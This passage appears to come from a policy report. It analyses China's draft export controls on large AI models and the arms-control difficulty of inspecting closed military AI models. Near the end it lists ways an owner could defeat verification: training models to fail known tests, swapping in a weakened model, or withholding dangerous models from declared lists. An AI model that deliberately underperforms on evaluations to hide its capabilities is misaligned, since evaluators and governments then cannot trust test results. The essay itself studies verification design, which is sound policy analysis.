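The announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. Until the revised list comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the export with the Commerce Ministry, even if it was already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list. Registration is not a licence. Exporters must judge for themselves whether they need to register, according to the ministry's answers in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

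The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted by the Korean law firm Yulchon on 1 December, still expected the ministries to settle the scope later. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, also calls the change a proposal, but the firm may have written it before the consultation ended.

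### Which models the draft would cover

A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests. One test is based on the number of parameters (individual weights).

| Test | Chinese models that meet it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ FLOP of training | None released by 20 October | Understates models that use only a small share of their weights at a time |
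| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B and, since November, Qwen4-Max | Developers can choose a size just under the limit |
| A place in the global top ten at the time of export | Unclear, but possibly many | The draft names no ranking body |

ChinaTalk explains that a model could rank in the top ten for overall performance, a specialised skill, number of user requests, safety or training efficiency. A fairly weak model that many people use might therefore need a licence. A model that slipped to eleventh place might no longer need one, even though its abilities hadn't changed, but it would still breach a capability ban with a fixed limit.

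At present the parameter test matters more than the FLOP test. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 71 billion of them for each token, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. By the same rule of thumb as for DeepSeek V3, Alibaba would have needed about 235 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, more than six times the 36 trillion it used for an earlier flagship, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*. Many more models will probably pass the parameter limit soon. The Straits Times reported that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

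The Straits Times also described the size limit as applying to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could harm national security or public safety. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal both treat such data as a separate entry. If they are right, a model above 2 trillion parameters needs a licence regardless of its training data.

None of these three tests measures whether a model is dangerous, though the proposed prohibitions come closer. As Akin summarises them, one covers AI that writes malicious code, adapts it to get past defences and generates variants that security software won't detect. It applies if the AI meets certain technical thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A model that could take down a power grid might well qualify. AI that helps people find software flaws would need only a licence,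 presumably because defenders use it too.

A developer can respond to the prohibition by removing a model's attack skills, but a 2.4-trillion-parameter model will still need a licence. To avoid needing one, the developer would have to build a smaller model or keep the weights in China.

### Weights need a licence and online access does not

The Commerce Ministry has promised automatic licences for several kinds of export, including the open release of AI technology. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokesperson as saying companies would essentially get approval as soon as they file. Technology that is already public would need no licence. According to Akin, automatic licensing may be available for restricted technologies, which excludes the prohibited attack tools.

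With these promises, the draft threatens open release much less than the controls alone would. But the promises depend on the final rules, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat them as exemptions already in force. According to ChinaTalk, developers have an incentive to publish large models before the list becomes final, since the controls wouldn't apply to models that were already public.

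Under China's proposed export controls, foreign customers could keep using restricted models through apps, websites and other online services without an export licence. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) describes this as a separation between underlying capabilities, such as weights, and the services built on them. A Chinese company that gave a foreign customer the weights would be exporting technology even if it kept all the intellectual property. Putting the model on its own servers abroad would also count as an export, though the company might get an automatic licence.

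Requiring a licence to release weights, but not to offer access through a website, makes commercial sense. It complicates verification, though, because testers can run stronger tests when they have the weights. They will lose little if officials approve open releases as quickly as they promise, but if officials start refusing licences for the best models, testers will be able to examine those models only through the website.

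The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can stop the release of open models, but is not doing so. In Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, a researcher defended the draft, stressing the automatic licences and dismissing foreign talk of "barriers". These accounts are compatible, since a government can approve every release for now and still keep the power to refuse.

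### What Chinese developers did next

Some developers kept publishing and completed the new paperwork. On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and finished the procedures for open release and overseas licensing, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) notes that the announcement named no model versions, destination countries or authorisation documents.

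The evidence is firmer for MiniMax. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that the company said it had registered some recent and forthcoming models. Neither case shows how officials would treat a model with a prohibited ability.

Moonshot and Tencent reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4, and the weights of both models became available for download. This looks like the second response, removing the ability and publishing. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that stripping attack material from training data was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not perfect. If he is right about the cost, the model above would predict this choice for companies that value openness. But either company may have kept a stronger version.

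Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, the day after the consultation closed. It withheld the weights and promised to publish smaller models from the series, as The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports. This resembles the third response, publishing a weaker model and keeping a stronger one. But Alibaba says it also removed attack material from Qwen4-Max's training data. If so, the closed model may be better in general without being much better at attacking a power grid.

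### Whether the draft caused any of this

The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, only a week after the announcement. If it reduced the model's hacking ability by filtering the original training data, it almost certainly started before the announcement. The draft could still have been the cause, because officials had been consulting companies since the first half of the year, according to the state-media account, and Moonshot may have known roughly what was coming. Moonshot could also have reduced the ability later, by fine-tuning the model.

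Alibaba provides the best evidence that the draft affected open release. In August it promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which has more than 2 trillion parameters. In November, while the draft was circulating, it kept a model of 2.4 trillion parameters closed. However, it had also kept Qwen3-Max, a model of just over 1 trillion parameters, closed in September 2025, more than a year before the draft.

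Revenue explains that earlier decision at least as well. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and can charge for online access, so it may gain less from open release than a start-up. Revenue would also explain why Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max when it could apparently have used the same interim registration as MiniMax. If automatic licences become available and Alibaba still keeps its largest models closed, revenue will be the better explanation. If it publishes them soon after getting a licence, uncertainty about the rules probably mattered more.

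The chip shortage mostly pushes companies towards open release. A company that can't serve many customers from its own data centres has a reason to let them run the model on their own machines. That reason weakens as the company's computing capacity grows. Alibaba wants 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032 and is developing its own chips, so it may be better placed than Moonshot to keep a popular model closed. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether companies close their models as they gain capacity, including models that none of the draft's three tests would cover.

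Developers may also have become more worried about misuse. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Worry about misuse explains better than the proposed controls why Alibaba removed attack material from Qwen4-Max, whose weights it wasn't going to publish. Foreigners can use Qwen4-Max online without an export licence, so the controls gave Alibaba little reason to remove the material. It might still have done so because the smaller open models share the same training data, or because it expects to deploy Qwen4-Max abroad.

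Records showing when each company decided to filter its data would help separate these explanations. So would a comparison with developers outside China, who face similar worries about misuse but not the Chinese rules. A cluster of new Chinese models just under 2 trillion parameters would suggest that the draft had influenced developers, particularly if other countries' models showed no such cluster. Beijing could settle part of the question by publishing the number of licences it grants and refuses, and how long each decision takes.

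### How far an export control resembles a ban

Unlike a capability ban, an export control lets a company keep a restricted model at home. In the numerical example, the expected penalty for closing the model would fall from 1 to 0. Publishing the model unchanged would then make sense only if openness were worth more than 9, and removing the ability would be better than closing the model only if c were less than o. An export control of the same severity therefore pushes developers to close their models slightly more than a capability ban does.

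That difference matters little to a developer willing to cheat, because it expects to get away with keeping a closed model. China's experience may be a fair guide to how such a developer would choose between open and closed release under a ban. It is a poor guide to how an honest developer would choose, because closing the model would satisfy the export control, but complying with the ban would require removing the banned ability or deleting the model.

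The penalties also differ, because the Chinese government can punish a company in Hangzhou or Beijing directly, whereas a treaty would depend on governments being willing to act against their own companies or one another. The Chinese draft also gives foreign inspectors no role, so it can't show whether companies would close their models to avoid foreign testing.

Several Chinese companies published strong models in the two months after the announcement, and two of them reportedly weakened their models' hacking skills before release. This counts against the simplest prediction, that any threatened restriction on dangerous capabilities would quickly end open release. But those companies had the prospect of automatic licences, which a capability ban would not offer.

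## Whether Washington and Beijing would accept inspection of what they keep closed

Foreign testers can't examine an army's secret model unless its government lets them in, and governments have rarely allowed foreign inspection of any weapon. They may refuse because they want to cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that honest governments refuse too, because inspectors looking for banned weapons would also see other secrets.

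### When no agreement is possible

Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. Inspection has to be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting government would rather use what it learns to attack or out-arm the other side than keep the agreement. If inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would reveal that much, no agreement is possible.

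The earlier model of detection and penalty shows how this can happen. If the banned capability is worth 2 to an army and the penalty is 10, the chance of detection must be at least 0.2. Suppose the chance is 0.1 without inspectors, and every further 0.1 reveals secrets worth 1 to the inspecting government. If that government would break the agreement to exploit secrets worth more than 3, the army can safely allow inspection up to a chance of 0.4. (The new numbers are invented too.)

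| Value of the capability to the army | Value of the secrets revealed by each extra 0.1 | Least detection needed | Most the army can safely allow | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Possible |
| 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.16 | Impossible |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Impossible |

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed only whether the other side was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

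Governments can also do without inspectors if they can see enough from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than equally powerful warships, because they aren't large objects that look different from civilian technology. A model for attacking power grids would be hard to limit for the same reason.

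A total ban needs closer monitoring than a partial limit. If a treaty allows a hundred nuclear weapons, a government gains little by hiding one more, but under a total ban a single hidden weapon could matter a great deal. A capability ban is total in this sense, since one undeclared model is enough to attack a power grid.

Their comparison of two nuclear bans also carries over fairly well to AI. Inspectors can check a ban on producing fissile material at a few large plants, but they might have to visit many military bases to check a ban on turning that material into bombs. Training a large model is like producing the material, while fine-tuning a downloaded model on records of network intrusions is more like assembling the bomb.

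### What an inspector could take away

An inspector who copied a model's weights would have the whole model, whereas one who saw a missile in a Soviet factory could describe it but couldn't take it home. The files for even a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro would fit on a portable drive. If the copied model had the banned ability, the inspection would have spread that ability to a second government.

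Guarded rooms and confidential computing could prevent copying, if the army trusted them, but inspectors could still learn secrets by watching a test. They might see the model attack the replica grid through a software flaw that only the army had known about, or see it perform badly and discover a weakness. British officials worried about exposing weakness in the early 1930s, when the navy's stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and Britain resisted the inspections that France wanted.

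Britain was an open society, but Coe and Vaynman expect closed states to find inspection more dangerous. If the army owns the sites and the government controls the press, an inspector might discover corruption, economic trouble or dissent in the ranks. Foreigners already know much of what an inspector might find in a country with a free press and sites owned by civilian firms.

By this reasoning, inspection would harm China more than the United States. But the United States probably has more to lose from copying, because its closed models are ahead. Each government therefore has its own reason to refuse inspection.

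### From Open Skies to the 1987 missile treaty

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military sites and let each other photograph them from the air. Soviet leaders rejected this "Open Skies" proposal as espionage. They had reason to object, since the proposal came with no limit on weapons and Moscow would have given up secrets for little in return. The Americans also stood to learn more, because so much about their own country was already public.

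American officials had doubts about inspection too. A 1951 CIA report, which Coe and Vaynman quote, warned that more thorough inspection would increase the risk of "sensitive disclosures by the US".

The Soviet Union's refusal of Open Skies protected its secrets for only a few years. American spy planes began flying over the country in 1956, and satellites followed in 1960. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making possible the first agreement to limit long-range missiles, which was signed in 1972 and needed no inspectors.

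Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count from space because their launchers could move at night. In talks between 1980 and 1983, the United States proposed inspecting almost any missile-related site at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods.

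The Americans proposed a narrower plan in the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987. Inspectors would have access to only one production facility, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting military strength. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987, and each country's inspectors went into the other's missile sites.

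Political change may have helped. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can persuade governments to risk intensive verification even when they expect deception. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 fits this argument, but his influence is hard to separate from that of the narrower inspection plan. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

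The Soviet Union probably gained from secrecy in 1955, for a while, but by 1987 its leaders thought an agreement was worth more to them, so the two cases don't show that closed states always gain from secrecy.

Iraq did much worse by refusing. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that guarded him. He had good reason to, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and Washington was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

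The closest AI equivalent of the 1987 sensor is a confidential test that reports only "pass" or "fail". But a dangerous ability is harder to recognise than a banned missile, and a model's owner can keep copies anywhere.

### What the two governments have agreed

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits related to AI". The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses the same words but replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither passage mentions limits or inspection. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue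 amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel or what each side would tell the other.

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences, and he announced no limit on what either country may build.

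Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention the military.

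The 2024 agreement on AI and nuclear weapons was narrower but firmer. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House put it in a statement and that an official Chinese summary echoed it.

Even if Xi agreed to everything Bessent described, the agreement restricts how armies use AI but not which models they may keep. An army could keep a model able to shut down a power grid and still comply if an officer approved each attack. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Inspectors would need evidence of who gave each order, which armies probably guard as closely as any model.

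None of these agreements requires either government, or any company, to show a closed model to the other side. Trump has given mixed signals about going further. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", but Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that after the Shenzhen summit he said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Reuters' account of the December meeting between his officials and the companies that signed the White House accord mentions no role for foreign inspectors.

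### What each side objects to

Neither government appears to have published a formal objection to inspection of closed AI models, perhaps because neither has proposed it. Their statements on related subjects suggest how they would respond to such a proposal.

"When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Trump said in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more. He was talking about sharing in general, not about a plan for inspectors, but a president who thinks this way is unlikely to give Chinese officials access to the weights of the best American models.

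American companies would probably cite trade secrets, as the US government did when it rejected inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. The armed forces would object to foreigners entering classified networks. During the missile talks, even experts who usually favoured arms control worried about "Soviets crawling around our most sensitive production facilities".

China puts more emphasis on sovereignty. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it asks countries to respect one another's sovereignty when they supply AI. Beijing has also long resisted nuclear arms talks, and Asia Financial notes that China has never formally detailed its arsenal. Given that record, it seems unlikely to give other countries a list of its military AI models.

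Chinese officials would also suspect the inspectors' motives. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared falling behind. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Officials who believe the United States is trying to hold back Chinese AI could see an American inspector as part of that effort.

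Both governments worry about technology theft, and Asia Times expected intellectual property to be near the top of the September agenda. China's draft export controls could also hinder inspection if Chinese officials treated giving weights to a foreign inspector as an export. The models an inspector would most want to see are too good at cyberattacks to qualify for a licence.

### Exchanges that might be acceptable

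Sharing test methods is the easiest exchange to imagine, because Bessent has already described something like it. Each government would run the agreed tests on its own closed models at home. To check that their laboratories were equally competent, both could first test the same published model and compare scores. This would help if both governments were honest, but it would do almost nothing to catch one that lied about its closed models, left some untested or trained them to fail the known tests.

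An owner could also let foreign observers watch a closed model attack the replica grid without giving them access to its weights. If the observers chose the tasks on the day, the owner couldn't prepare for them individually. The owner could still substitute a weakened model, or use such poor tools that a capable model failed. A failure would therefore show little more than a refusal on a public chat page does, though a success would be convincing evidence of the ability.

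If the United States and China examined equal numbers of each other's open and closed models, China would probably gain more. Suppose each side examined three of each. Both can already download the open models, so only the closed ones would provide new access. China would get to test models like GPT-6 Astra, while the United States would get Alibaba's and ByteDance's closed models, which are probably weaker. Washington might call this unfair. Beijing could reply that American testers have been examining Chinese companies' best models for more than a year, while China has had no comparable access.

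How much cheating this exchange caught would depend on who chose the models to test. Suppose each government lists ten closed models, one of which has the banned ability. The other side picks three at random for a confidential test that detects the ability 90 per cent of the time. The chance of catching it is 0.3 × 0.9, or 27 per cent. Three tests are just enough to deter an army if the ability is worth 2 to it and the penalty is 10. If the ability is worth 5, the inspectors have to test six models. If the owner picks the models, or leaves the dangerous one off the list, the inspectors will never test it.

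Coe and Vaynman suggest giving access to a third party that reports only whether each side is complying. This would largely remove the trade-off between verification and secrecy if both governments trusted the third party to be competent and impartial and to keep secrets. UK AISI has the skills, but it works closely with its US counterpart, CAISI, so Beijing would probably want a different inspector or an equal say in running the tests. Even an inspector that both sides trusted would miss undeclared models.
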